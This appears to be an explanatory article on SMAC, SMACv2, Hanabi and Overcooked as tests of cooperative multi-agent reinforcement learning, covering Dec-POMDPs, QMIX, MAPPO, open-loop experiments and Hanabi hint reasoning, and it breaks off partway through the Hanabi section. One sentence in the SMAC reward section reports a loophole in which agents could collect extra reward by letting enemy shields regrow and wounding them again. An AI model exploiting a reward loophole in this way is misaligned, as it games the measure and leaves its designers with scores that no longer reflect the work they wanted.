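# StarCraft, Hanabi and Overcooked as tests of AI cooperation

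## What these benchmarks are and what was claimed for them

AI researchers use SMAC, Hanabi and Overcooked to measure how well programs play as a team. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II in which a separate program controls each fighting unit. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. It already had a following among people when *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for machines. Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen and prepare dishes against the clock. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version to study how programs work alongside people.

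The games look nothing alike, but in all three every player receives the team's score. Researchers call games scored this way cooperative. They don't yet know how far success at such games carries over to dealings between parties who want different things.

### Learning from one shared number

Most of the programs discussed here learn by reinforcement learning. At each time step a program, called an agent, observes something about its situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward it can expect. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is harder when several agents learn at once. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, so it changes whenever they learn something. The number of possible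 combined actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A team that receives a single reward also has a credit-assignment problem, because if one agent does something useful while its teammate blunders, it is impossible to tell from the reward alone which of them earned it.

Simulation makes training somewhat easier because the learning algorithm can use every agent's observations and the full state of the game, provided that each agent acts only on its own observations once trained. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes it as the most common approach.

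The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato writes it as

$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{O_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

- $I$ is the set of $n$ agents, and $S$ the set of states the world can be in, with a probability distribution over starting states.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes a joint action $a$.
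- $T(s, a, s')$ is the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $O_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ might observe, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward for taking joint action $a$ in state $s$.
- $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

All agents share one reward, so it has no subscript, while actions and observations have an $i$ because each agent has its own. In the more general model, which Du and colleagues call a Markov game, every agent has its own reward function $R_i$. They obtain the cooperative case by setting $R_1 = R_2 = \dots = R_N = R$.

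Each agent follows a local policy $\pi_i$, which depends only on its own history of actions and observations. The local policies together form the joint policy $\pi$, and the team's aim is to make one quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the shared reward after the first step, $r_2$ is the shared reward after the second, and so on. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that can happen when the team follows $\pi$. All the agents share one $J$.

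This can still be extremely hard. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether even a two-agent team can reach a given expected reward is complete for nondeterministic exponential time, which rules out any polynomial-time algorithm. They give the example of two robots pushing a box, where each has only its own sensors and communicating takes time away from pushing. By Amato's formula, an agent with two actions, two possible observations and five steps to play has $2^{31}$ deterministic policies, about two billion, and a pair of such agents has about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ joint policies. The problem is hard because the agents have different information. If every agent could see the full state, ordinary single-agent methods would apply, with the joint action treated as a single action.

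The benchmarks differ in how much of the state each player can see. Samvelyan and colleagues model SMAC as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each unit sees only within a fixed radius. Bard and colleagues place Hanabi in a neighbouring class, the decentralised Markov decision process, because the players together see the full state, though none sees it alone. Carroll and colleagues model Overcooked as a multi-agent Markov decision process with no hidden information and, again, a single reward function $R$.

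### Shared, mixed and opposed interests

Game theorists had a vocabulary for this long before there were learning agents. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) complained that the usual division into zero-sum and nonzero-sum games leaves out the direct opposite of the zero-sum game. His example has Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty on separate trains, out of contact, each choosing whether to get off at the next station. If Holmes wins a prize when they get off at different stations and Moriarty wins it when they get off at the same one, the game is pure conflict. If both are rewarded for getting off at the same station, whichever it is, the game is pure coordination. If both gain by meeting but Holmes gains more at one station and Moriarty more at another, they need each other but also have something to fight over. Schelling called this last kind a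 mixed-motive game, and specified that the mixture lies in the relation between the players, not in any confusion about what either of them wants.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, use the same division. When one agent's payoff rises, the others' also rise in a game of pure common interest and fall in a game of pure conflicting interest. Mixed-motive games fill what they call the broad middle. These include social dilemmas, in which each player gains by a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it, as when everyone fishing a lake catches as much as they can.

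A game with a shared reward is a common-interest game in the strictest sense, because players who receive the same reward and maximise its expected total must agree about both outcomes and risks. Players who only rank the outcomes the same way can still disagree about risk. For example, one may prefer a certain middling result and the other a coin toss between a better and a worse one. Schelling notes this in a footnote and tightens his definition to exclude such cases.

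SMAC is purely cooperative even though it consists of battles, because the only learners are allies who share one reward. The enemy army follows the game's built-in script and learns nothing, so for the team it is part of the environment. Dafoe and colleagues name Hanabi and Overcooked as games of pure common interest. They add that research on mixed motives will have to complement this work, because mixed motives raise problems of trust, deception and commitment.

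Most human interactions also involve mixed motives. The scientific background to the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics, which Schelling shared with Robert Aumann, highlights Schelling's insistence that almost all decisions involving several people combine common and conflicting interests. *Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit in the Cooperative AI Foundation's introductory curriculum, describes virtually all human interactions as mixed-motive, including those within a family or a sports team.

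### Partners, conventions and other minds

Two agents that share a reward can still fail to coordinate if more than one convention would work. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose a handshake or a fist bump, scoring +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. One pair trained together may settle on handshakes, and another pair trained separately may settle on fist bumps. Both pairs then score a perfect 1, but if they swap partners, each new pair scores −1.

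Both habits are conventions, arbitrary agreements about what an action means or who does what, and they work only if the partners share them. In Hanabi, one team might use a hint about blue cards to mean "play this" while another uses a hint about red cards. Schelling thought that many rules of etiquette survive in the same way, because everyone expects everyone else to expect people to follow them.

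Self-play means training and testing a team made of the same agent, or of agents that learned together, and its measure is the $J(\pi)$ given above. Cross-play takes agents from separate training runs and mixes them. For two separately trained pairs, $\pi$ and $\rho$, the cross-play score that Muglich and colleagues define comes to

$$XP(\pi, \rho) = \frac{J(\pi^1, \rho^2) + J(\rho^1, \pi^2)}{2}$$

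The superscript marks the seat, so the formula averages over the two ways of seating one player from each team. A team that scores high in self-play and low in cross-play has learned little beyond how to play with its own members.

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of playing well with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several designers who may agree in advance on a training method but not on the strategies it produces. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score 1 point if they pick the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so the strangers can expect at most 0.1 points. If one lever is instead worth 0.9, a pair trained by self-play has no reason to choose it, since the pair can settle on one of the other nine and score the full point. Two strangers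 should both choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out. They then get 0.9 for certain, against an expected 0.11 from guessing among the rest.

In zero-shot coordination, Hu and colleagues assume that the partner is a stranger who has also prepared to meet strangers. In the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, the partner may be anyone, and the agent typically learns about it as they play. The zero-shot problem has been hard to define exactly. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) formalised the version in which designers share an algorithm but no labels for actions, and found that solving it optimally requires an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. They concluded that the formal problem did not capture the original aim of coordinating without arbitrary agreements.

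An agent that shares no convention with its partner may still be able to work out what the partner is trying to do. Bard and colleagues use "theory of mind" to mean explaining and predicting what others do by attributing beliefs, intentions and a point of view to them. In their example, a driver comes up behind a row of stopped cars, cannot see why they have stopped, and infers that someone is crossing the road. A Hanabi beginner reasons in a similar way when told that a certain card is red. The hint leaves out the card's number, but there would be little point in the hint unless the card were playable, so the beginner plays it. An agent with a fixed code in which "red" means "play" would make the same move, so a spectator could not tell from that move alone whether the player had inferred the hint's purpose or followed a code.

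The word "cooperation" covers at least three abilities, and the driving examples in Dafoe and colleagues include all of them. The first is acting in step, as when drivers keep to the same side of the road. The second is inferring what someone else believes, as when a driver judges whether a pedestrian who is looking at a phone has noticed the car. The third is reaching an outcome that benefits both sides when their interests differ. A driver who wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic needs the driver in the next lane to make room, and that driver will do so only if the first can be relied on to keep moving and not stay there. The gain depends on a commitment that the first driver has some reason to break.

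Researchers use "cooperative" in different senses. Amato defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning as learning in which all agents share a single joint reward, so the word describes how the agents are scored. Dafoe and colleagues define Cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare, including when their interests conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes the field as focused primarily on mixed motives, partly because it expects commercial incentives to take care of the fully cooperative cases.

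### What the founding papers promised

All three founding papers are open about the shared reward. What they promise on top of it differs a good deal.

Samvelyan and colleagues complained that research on single agents had standard tests, such as a suite of Atari games, while research on teams mostly used one-off toy problems, so nobody could measure real progress. They offered SMAC as "a standard benchmark environment for years to come" for teams whose members act only on local observations. They said they designed the battles so that winning required particular combat techniques, such as concentrating fire on one enemy at a time without using more shots than needed to kill it. They wanted agents to share goals because results in games with differing interests depend on which opponents the tester picks, and because in many practical cases, such as traffic control, a single owner runs a distributed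 system and can say what it is for. In defining the Dec-POMDP, they write that all agents "share the same team reward function".

The Hanabi paper is the most ambitious of the three. Bard and colleagues argued that the game foregrounds reasoning about other agents' beliefs and intentions, and that techniques for such reasoning would be crucial in Hanabi and in "broader collaborative efforts, especially those with human partners". As evidence for the role of theory of mind, they noted that beginners give and read suggestive hints in their very first game, and that expert players' written guides explain conventions in terms of what each player will think. They called this role hard to quantify and wrote that theory of mind "appears" to matter in how humans learn and play. They set separate challenges for self-play and for ad hoc play, in which an agent sees ten games its new teammates have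 played among themselves and then joins them for one. The abstract describes the game as "purely cooperative gameplay", and a later passage refers to "cooperative rewards". Players share one score, with a point for each card in the five coloured stacks, up to 25.

Carroll and colleagues wanted agents that could coordinate with people. Self-play had produced programs that beat human experts at Go and other competitive games, but they warned that this success might depend on the games being competitive. They illustrate the problem with two small game trees. In the competitive one, a program that plans for the worst expects 3 points, but its human opponent errs and it gets 7. In the one with a common payoff, the program assumes its human partner will make the best move and expects 8, but the partner errs and both get 1. They designed their Overcooked kitchens to be hard for people to coordinate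 in, and hypothesised that agents trained only with other agents would do much worse with humans, and that human data would help. Players in these kitchens share all rewards. The second tree is labelled "common-payoff games", the formal model has a single reward function, and players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, "giving all players a reward of 20". Their review of earlier work briefly mentions attempts to teach agents to collaborate where rewards are not shared.

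## SMAC, the StarCraft micromanagement benchmark

Players of StarCraft II gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies, which they call macromanagement. They also steer individual units in battle, which they call micromanagement. SMAC consists only of micromanagement. Both armies are on the field at the start, and the battle ends when one of them is dead or time runs out, which counts as a defeat for the learning team. Samvelyan and colleagues chose 14 scenarios:

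| Scenario | Learning team | Enemy |
|---|---|---|
| `2s3z` | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | the same |
| `3s5z` | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| `1c3s5z` | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same |
| `bane_vs_bane` | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | the same |
| `5m_vs_6m` | 5 Marines | the same plus 1 Marine |
| `10m_vs_11m` | 10 Marines | the same plus 1 Marine |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 27 Marines | the same plus 3 Marines |
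| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | the same plus 1 Zealot |
| `MMM2` | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | the same plus 1 Marauder and 1 Marine |
| `corridor` | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings |
| `2c_vs_64zg` | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots |
| `3s_vs_5z` | 3 Stalkers | 5 Zealots |
| `2s_vs_1sc` | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler |

In four scenarios the armies are identical, and in five the enemy has the same kinds of unit but more of them. The other five set different kinds of unit against each other, and some of these require a particular trick. In `corridor`, for example, the six Zealots have to block a narrow passage so that the Zerglings can't attack from all sides. The software also includes other maps, such as `3m` (three Marines a side) and `8m_vs_9m`, which many papers use.

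Each unit observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and unit type of every ally and enemy within a radius of 9. It also receives the last actions of the allies it can see and some information about the terrain. It can't tell a dead teammate from one that is out of sight. At each step a unit can move in one of four directions, stop, or attack one enemy within a radius of 6 (Medivacs heal allies instead). Since each enemy adds an attack action, the number of actions ranges from 7 to 70 depending on the scenario. The environment also gives each unit a mask, which lists the actions that are currently valid.

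StarCraft's built-in script of hand-written rules controls the enemy units at the "very difficult" level and sends them to attack when the battle begins. Units in the ordinary game automatically return fire when attacked, but Samvelyan and colleagues disabled this for the learning team, so the agents have to learn to return fire.

By default, the team's shared reward consists of points for damage dealt, a bonus for each kill and a larger bonus for winning. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how the reward divides when three Stalkers fight five Zealots. Each Zealot has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, so the team can earn 750 points for damage, 50 for kills and 200 for the win. They also describe a loophole: because the original code makes every reward positive and shields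 grow back, a team might collect extra points by letting an enemy recover and then wounding it again. A higher reward therefore may not mean more wins. The main measure is the win rate, typically over 32 test battles.

### Focus fire and kiting

The most important technique is focus fire, in which several units attack the same enemy until it dies before moving on to the next. This reduces the damage the allies take. Suppose each side has three units with 3 hit points each, and every living unit deals 1 point of damage per step. If the allies each shoot at a different enemy, all three enemies stay alive through the third step and deal 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 points of damage. If the allies all shoot at the same enemy, one enemy dies per step and the enemies deal 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points.

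The allies fire nine shots whether they spread their fire or concentrate it. They have nine hit points in total, so when they spread their fire, both armies die together. When they concentrate it, and each enemy keeps shooting at its own target, two allies survive. Units also have to avoid overkill, which means firing more shots at an enemy than it takes to kill it. If the target had only two hit points left, the third ally should shoot at another enemy.

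Kiting means making an enemy give chase while staying far enough away to take little or no damage. Stalkers shoot from a distance and Zealots fight at close quarters, so three Stalkers lose to five Zealots if they stand still. They have to retreat, turn and shoot, and retreat again, for at least 100 steps. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents needed a memory of earlier steps to learn this, but they did well without one on the easy `3s5z` map.

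To check whether simple focus fire was enough, "The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge" also tests a program that sends the whole team against the nearest enemy until it dies, then against the next nearest. The program did relatively poorly across the 14 scenarios, even though it ignored the limits on what each unit can see. The scenarios therefore take more skill than following this rule, but the extra skill isn't necessarily coordination, since a unit also has to learn when to retreat and which enemies are dangerous to it.

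### How QMIX trains a team

*Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes QMIX, which became a standard point of comparison on SMAC. QMIX addresses the large number of joint actions a team can take. A Marine facing six enemies has 12 actions, so five Marines have $12^5 = 248{,}832$ joint actions at every step. Comparing all of them would be slow, and it would not determine how each Marine should act when it sees only its own surroundings.

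QMIX works as follows.

1. Each unit has a network that takes in the unit's current observation and last action and keeps a memory of earlier ones. It outputs a score $Q_a$ for each action the unit could take.
2. The unit takes the action with the highest score. During training it sometimes acts at random instead, so that it tries other things.
3. A mixing network combines the scores of the chosen actions into one number, $Q_{tot}$, which estimates the team's total future reward. Further networks, called hypernetworks, set the weights of the mixing network from the full state of the battle, and they make every weight zero or positive.
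4. The algorithm compares $Q_{tot}$ with a target, $y = r + \gamma \max Q_{tot}'$, where $r$ is the reward the team has just received and $Q_{tot}'$ is the estimate for the next step. It then adjusts all the networks to shrink the squared difference. The correction passes back through the mixing network to each unit's own network, so each unit learns from the shared reward.
5. After training, the mixing network and the hypernetworks are no longer needed. Each unit keeps only its own network.

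The non-negative weights enforce what Rashid and colleagues call the monotonicity condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every unit } a$$

Raising one unit's score never lowers the team's estimate, so each unit can choose its action alone. If one unit in any joint action switches to the action it scores highest while the others stay as they are, its $Q_a$ rises or stays the same, so $Q_{tot}$ can't fall. The same is true as each of the other units switches in turn, so $Q_{tot}$ ends at least as high as it started. Since this works from any starting point, no joint action has a higher $Q_{tot}$ than the one the units reach separately. With 12 actions each, five Marines need to compare only $5 \times 12 = 60$ scores.

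As a result, QMIX can't exactly represent a situation in which a unit's best action depends on what another unit does at the same moment. Rashid and colleagues give an example with two players who each choose A or B. They earn 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A and 1 if they differ. Each player does better by matching its partner, so no single ranking of its actions is right in both cases. QMIX still finds the choice that earns 8. In the handshake game described earlier, both ways of matching earn the same reward, so a player has no reason to rank either action first until it knows what its partner will do.

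Dependence of this kind is a large part of what people mean by coordination. If SMAC were full of it, QMIX ought to do badly, yet it was the best of the methods that Samvelyan and colleagues first tested. Tao and colleagues explain why. Most of the reward comes from damage, and within a single step a unit's action affects only the damage that unit does, so one unit's mistake costs the team little. They illustrate this with two units facing three enemies, one of which is already wounded. The numbers are invented to show relative advantages:

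| | Wounded enemy | Second enemy | Third enemy | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wounded enemy** | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| **Second enemy** | 1.1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| **Third enemy** | 1.1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| **No attack** | −0.9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

This is a coordination problem because a unit does best by shooting at the same enemy as its partner. It is an easy one, since shooting at the wounded enemy has the highest average across the partner's possible choices (0.875, against 0.775 for either healthy enemy). If both units shoot at the weakest enemy they can see, they focus their fire without either knowing what the other will do.

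Tao and colleagues contrast this with a hunting game in which eight predators chase eight prey. Two predators must choose "capture" on the same prey at the same time to earn 10 points, and the team receives a penalty if only one tries. With a penalty of 2, QMIX failed under its usual settings and succeeded only when it explored randomly for longer. With a penalty of 5, it failed even with the extra exploration. Their own method, built for such games, did much better there. But on `6h_vs_8z`, where focus fire is a key tactic, its results differed only slightly from QMIX's.

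### MAPPO and independent learners

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) adapted proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common single-agent algorithm. PPO trains a policy network, which gives each action a probability, and a value network, which estimates how much reward to expect. When an action turns out better than expected, PPO makes it more likely, but limits how far the probabilities can move in one update. In MAPPO, the multi-agent version, the value network also receives information about the whole battle. MAPPO uses this network only during training, so units still act on their own observations.

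In independent PPO, even the value network sees only what a single unit sees, and each unit treats its teammates as part of the environment. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that this worked very well, although in theory it should go wrong because the environment changes as the teammates learn. Independent PPO beat QMIX on three of the hardest maps, `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor` and `6h_vs_8z`. When they removed PPO's limits on how far each update could go, it did poorly on all six maps they tried, and a lower learning rate did not make up the difference. They suggest that the limits protect each learner from sudden changes in its teammates.

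Yu and colleagues later ran all three methods on 23 maps. By their figures, independent PPO had a median win rate above 95% on 17 of them. These are the median win rates, in per cent, on some of the harder ones, with the better of two versions of MAPPO:

| Scenario | Independent PPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| `5m_vs_6m` | 87.5 | 89.1 | 75.8 |
| `MMM2` | 86.7 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 82.8 | 84.4 | 82.8 |
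| `27m_vs_30m` | 69.5 | 93.8 | 39.1 |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 84.4 | 88.3 | 9.4 |
| `corridor` | 98.4 | 100.0 | 84.4 |

Information about the whole battle clearly helped on `27m_vs_30m`, the map with the most learning units, but helped little elsewhere. More recent results are similar. In *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), independent PPO won 78.0% of battles on `5m_vs_6m`, against 75.2% for MAPPO. The paper's own method, which divides credit among units more carefully, won 87.0%, so training the units as a team can improve results.

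"Independent" is a slightly misleading word for these learners. They still receive the team's reward, and in the experiments of Schroeder de Witt and colleagues all units share the same network weights, so whatever one unit learns the others learn too. The researchers also showed that independent PPO is prone to fail in a hunting game with a penalty for acting alone, like the one above. They concluded that this obstacle does not seem to be present on the SMAC maps where independent PPO did well. One explanation they offered is that a battle lasts many steps, so units can join a difficult joint move one after another instead of all having to get it right at once.

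### The open-loop experiment

Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether the units need to observe the battle at all. They trained agents that saw only the time step and their own identity. These agents can't react to the battle, so they can only learn a fixed script of what to do at each step, which researchers call an open-loop policy. For comparison, they also trained ordinary closed-loop agents, whose actions depend on observations, and gave them the usual observations plus the time step.

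They first trained open-loop agents with MAPPO, then tried QMIX on the maps where those agents had not won every battle. Training used the full state of the battle, as usual. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

The MAPPO agents without observations did as well as those with them on `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z` and `bane_vs_bane`. They did much worse than the agents with observations on `8m_vs_9m` and `27m_vs_30m`, but still won often. They learned nothing useful on `2c_vs_64zg`, but the QMIX version performed well there and on `MMM2`. The only maps on which neither method produced a good open-loop policy were `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, `corridor`, `6h_vs_8z` and `5m_vs_6m`.

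Both kinds of agent also had the mask of valid actions, which excludes attacks on enemies that are out of range. An open-loop agent therefore had some indirect information about where the enemies were, so its success doesn't prove that a completely blind script would win. But the mask contains nothing about any unit's health or what the allies are doing, which a unit would presumably need to know to coordinate its fire.

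Such scripts can work because SMAC battles hardly vary. If a battle always starts in the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, then once every unit has a fixed rule for choosing actions, the whole battle is fixed too. A unit that can't see the far side of the map loses nothing, since the right action at step 20, for example, is always the same and the unit has already learned it in training. In such a game there is always a best joint policy that depends only on the time step and each unit's identity. The units still have different information, which makes decentralised problems so hard in theory, but here none of them needs the information it lacks.

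Rashid and colleagues list randomness among SMAC's features, because the enemy behaves differently from one battle to the next and the delay between shots varies. The open-loop results suggest that this variation matters little on most maps. Finding a winning script may still take a great deal of search, so success on these maps is an achievement for a learning algorithm. But the units learn to coordinate during training, and in battle they can largely repeat what they learned.

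Ellis and colleagues then tested the same idea by masking observations. They recorded the value estimates, $Q_{tot}$, of trained QMIX teams over thousands of battles, then trained new networks to predict those estimates with some or all of the observations set to zero. With everything hidden except the passage of time, the typical error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%. On `27m_vs_30m`, the error was 5.1% with everything hidden and 3.6% with nothing hidden. The largest gap was on `5m_vs_6m`, where hiding everything raised the error from 14% to 21%.

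They also hid one group of features at a time to see how much each helped predict how well a battle would go. On `2c_vs_64zg`, hiding everything about the other Colossus, the agent's one teammate, raised the error only from 1.8% to 1.9%, while hiding the enemies raised it to 7.0%.

This test is weaker evidence than the results from the open-loop agents. A network can predict fairly well how a battle will go without being able to choose good actions, especially in a game where a single action changes the total reward so little. On `corridor`, the error with everything hidden was only 7.8%, yet no open-loop policy learned to win there.

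### Meaningful partial observability

Ellis and colleagues used these results to distinguish meaningful partial observability from partial observability in general, a distinction that is also useful outside StarCraft. A game is partially observable if some of its state is hidden from a player. They call this meaningful only if one agent sees something that matters for another agent's choice, now or later, and the other agent doesn't know it and can't work it out from its own observations. Agents have nothing useful to share about a fact that none of them can see or that each can infer alone.

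By this standard SMAC has very little. Units can see further than they can shoot, so a unit can simply approach and attack whatever it sees. The armies start close together, so finding the enemy is easy and nearby allies mostly see the same things. A later audit of 37 benchmark scenarios examines the same question using information measurements on a reimplementation of SMAC.

### SMACv2

Ellis and colleagues built SMACv2 so that fixed scripts would not work. Before each battle, the program draws the units at random from three types, with fixed probabilities. Armies of equal size have the same composition, and if the enemy has more units, the extra ones come from the same random draw. Starting positions are also random. In some battles the allies start on one side of the map and the enemies mirror them on the other, and in others the allies start in the middle with enemies along the four diagonals.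 Units also have their true ranges from the game, with a minimum attack range of 2, whereas the original SMAC gave every type the same ranges. Battles vary in size from 5 against 5 to 20 against 23.

Open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of these maps. Ordinary agents won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal and very few when 20 units faced 23. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically, so using information about the whole battle in training still made little difference. Tao and colleagues found that their own method and QMIX also had similar win rates on SMACv2, and argue that this is because SMACv2 keeps SMAC's reward. The random battles force each unit to react to what it sees, but they don't seem to make its best action depend much more on what its teammates are doing at that moment.

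A separate extension, the extended partial observability challenge, pits six allies against five enemies and limits which enemies each ally can see. The first ally to spot an enemy can always see it when it is in range. Every other ally gets one random draw for that enemy, with probability $p$ of success. If the draw fails, that ally can't see the enemy for the rest of the battle, even at close range. Ellis and colleagues recommend $p = 0$, so that only the first ally to spot an enemy ever sees it. They also removed the mask of valid actions, because agents could have used it to work out which enemies were in range.

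QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some of the maps with $p = 1$, where every unit can see everything in range. Their win rates were low with $p = 0$, and $p = 0.5$ was about as hard. The units cannot send messages, so a unit that sees an enemy can only tell the others through how it moves and fights. The drop in win rates shows that the hidden information matters and that QMIX and MAPPO did not find a good way to share it.

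### Results in 2025 and 2026

Some of the original maps have little room left for improvement. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 98.8% for plain QMIX on `3m`, in a lightweight reimplementation of SMAC, so it could only check that its additions did no harm on that map.

SMACv2 remains harder than the original SMAC maps. The method proposed in *MAGIC* (2026) won between 83.4% and 97.8% of battles on the original maps, but 66.5% on SMACv2 with five Protoss units a side (Protoss is one of the three StarCraft races). In the same SMACv2 battles, the best of the five methods it was compared with won 52.4%, MAPPO 47.5% and QMIX 36.8%. *MASTARS* (2026) used QMIX to record SMACv2 battles for training other agents, and notes that the recordings fall far short of expert play. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware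 Sequential Communication* (2026), which lets agents exchange messages, describes its SMACv2 results as a limitation of its method, though its training runs there were short.

Results from different papers are hard to combine into a single ranking. MAPPO won 54.8% of battles on `corridor` in *MAGIC* and 100% in the experiments of Yu and colleagues, a difference larger than the improvement reported for most new methods. The highest achievable score on SMACv2 is also unclear, because its randomly generated battles may sometimes be impossible to win.

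### Coordination and theory of mind

A high win rate on SMAC shows that the units' actions are coordinated well enough to beat the scripted enemy, but it shows little more than that on maps where open-loop agents do as well as ordinary ones. A high score on `corridor` or `5m_vs_6m` is better evidence that units respond to what they see, though they may be responding mainly to the enemy rather than to each other. Nearly all of these results also come from self-play. In the main experiments, the units on a team learned together and share one set of network weights, so a unit's teammates are copies of itself with different identity numbers. The win rate therefore doesn't measure how well a unit would play with one from another training run.

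A team can win a battle without using the stratagem that the battle was designed to test. *HLSMAC* (2025) introduced StarCraft scenarios that are each built around a human stratagem, and tested 21 learning algorithms on them. Nearly 80% of the algorithm-scenario pairings never produced a win. One algorithm won 93% of its battles in one scenario, but the replays showed that it hadn't followed the intended stratagem.

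Samvelyan and colleagues didn't design SMAC to test theory of mind. In a paper on QMIX written with Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues name Hanabi as the benchmark for reasoning about other agents and present SMAC as a test of other things, such as large teams and long sequences of actions. The enemy follows a script, and a unit can often do well by attacking the weakest enemy in view, without knowing what its teammates believe.

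The extended partial observability challenge comes closest. A unit that can't see an enemy might notice an ally backing away and infer that something is there. But units that train together could also settle on a fixed code in which backing away means "enemy ahead", and their behavior would look the same, as with the Hanabi beginner's move.

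## Hanabi among partners trained together

A fixed sequence of moves doesn't work in Hanabi because the players shuffle the deck. Each player also sees the other players' cards, which those players need to know about but can't see themselves. Hanabi therefore has the meaningful partial observability that Ellis and colleagues found missing from SMAC.

### Rules and scoring

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and a single 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Players hold their cards facing outwards, five each in games of two or three players and four each in larger games. On each turn a player does one of three things:

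- **Hint.** The player points out all the cards of one colour, or all the cards of one rank, in a teammate's hand. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens. The hand must contain at least one such card.
- **Discard.** The player throws away a card, draws a new one and recovers a token.
- **Play.** If the card is the next one in its colour, it goes on the stack. If not, it goes on the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Either way the player draws a new card. Finishing a stack earns back a token.

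The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when everyone has had one more turn after the last card is drawn. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints per game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from finished stacks. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards they need to play, so a good team has to convey more with a hint than its literal content.

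The score is the number of cards on the stacks. Even perfect play can't always reach the maximum of 25, for example if all the 1s are at the bottom of the deck.

Papers differ on how to score a game in which the team loses all three lives. Bard and colleagues score it as zero, following the published rules. Much of the earlier research let the team keep its points. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) does the same in its study of language models, the best of which score about 15. The choice can reverse a ranking, as it does for two hand-written programs, SmartBot and FireFlower. FireFlower takes more risks because its creator wanted it to finish as many perfect games as possible. With two players, it leads SmartBot by 23.37 to 23.09 if lost games keep their points, but trails by 22.56 to 22.99 if they score zero.

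### An ordinary hint and a finesse

Bard and colleagues illustrate human play with a four-player game. The players, here called Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dan, take turns in that order. On Ana's turn, the white stack has reached 1 and the yellow stack 2, the red and blue stacks are empty, and both green 2s are in the discard pile. Ben holds a red 1, which the team needs, and a yellow 1, which it no longer needs. Cleo holds a blue 1 and a red 2.

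If Ana points out Ben's 1s, he won't know which of them to play. She points out his red card instead. As far as the literal hint goes, the card could be any red card from 1 to 5, but Ben can reason further:

1. Ana has spent a scarce token on this card, so she probably wants him to play it.
2. She could have pointed out Cleo's blue 1, which is playable, so she must have had a good reason to choose his card.
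3. The only red card that anyone can play now is a 1, so his card is a red 1.

Ben may learn something about the rest of his hand too. Pointing out a 1 would have been the more obvious way to get him to play the card, so Ana's choice of colour suggests that he holds another 1 that isn't playable.

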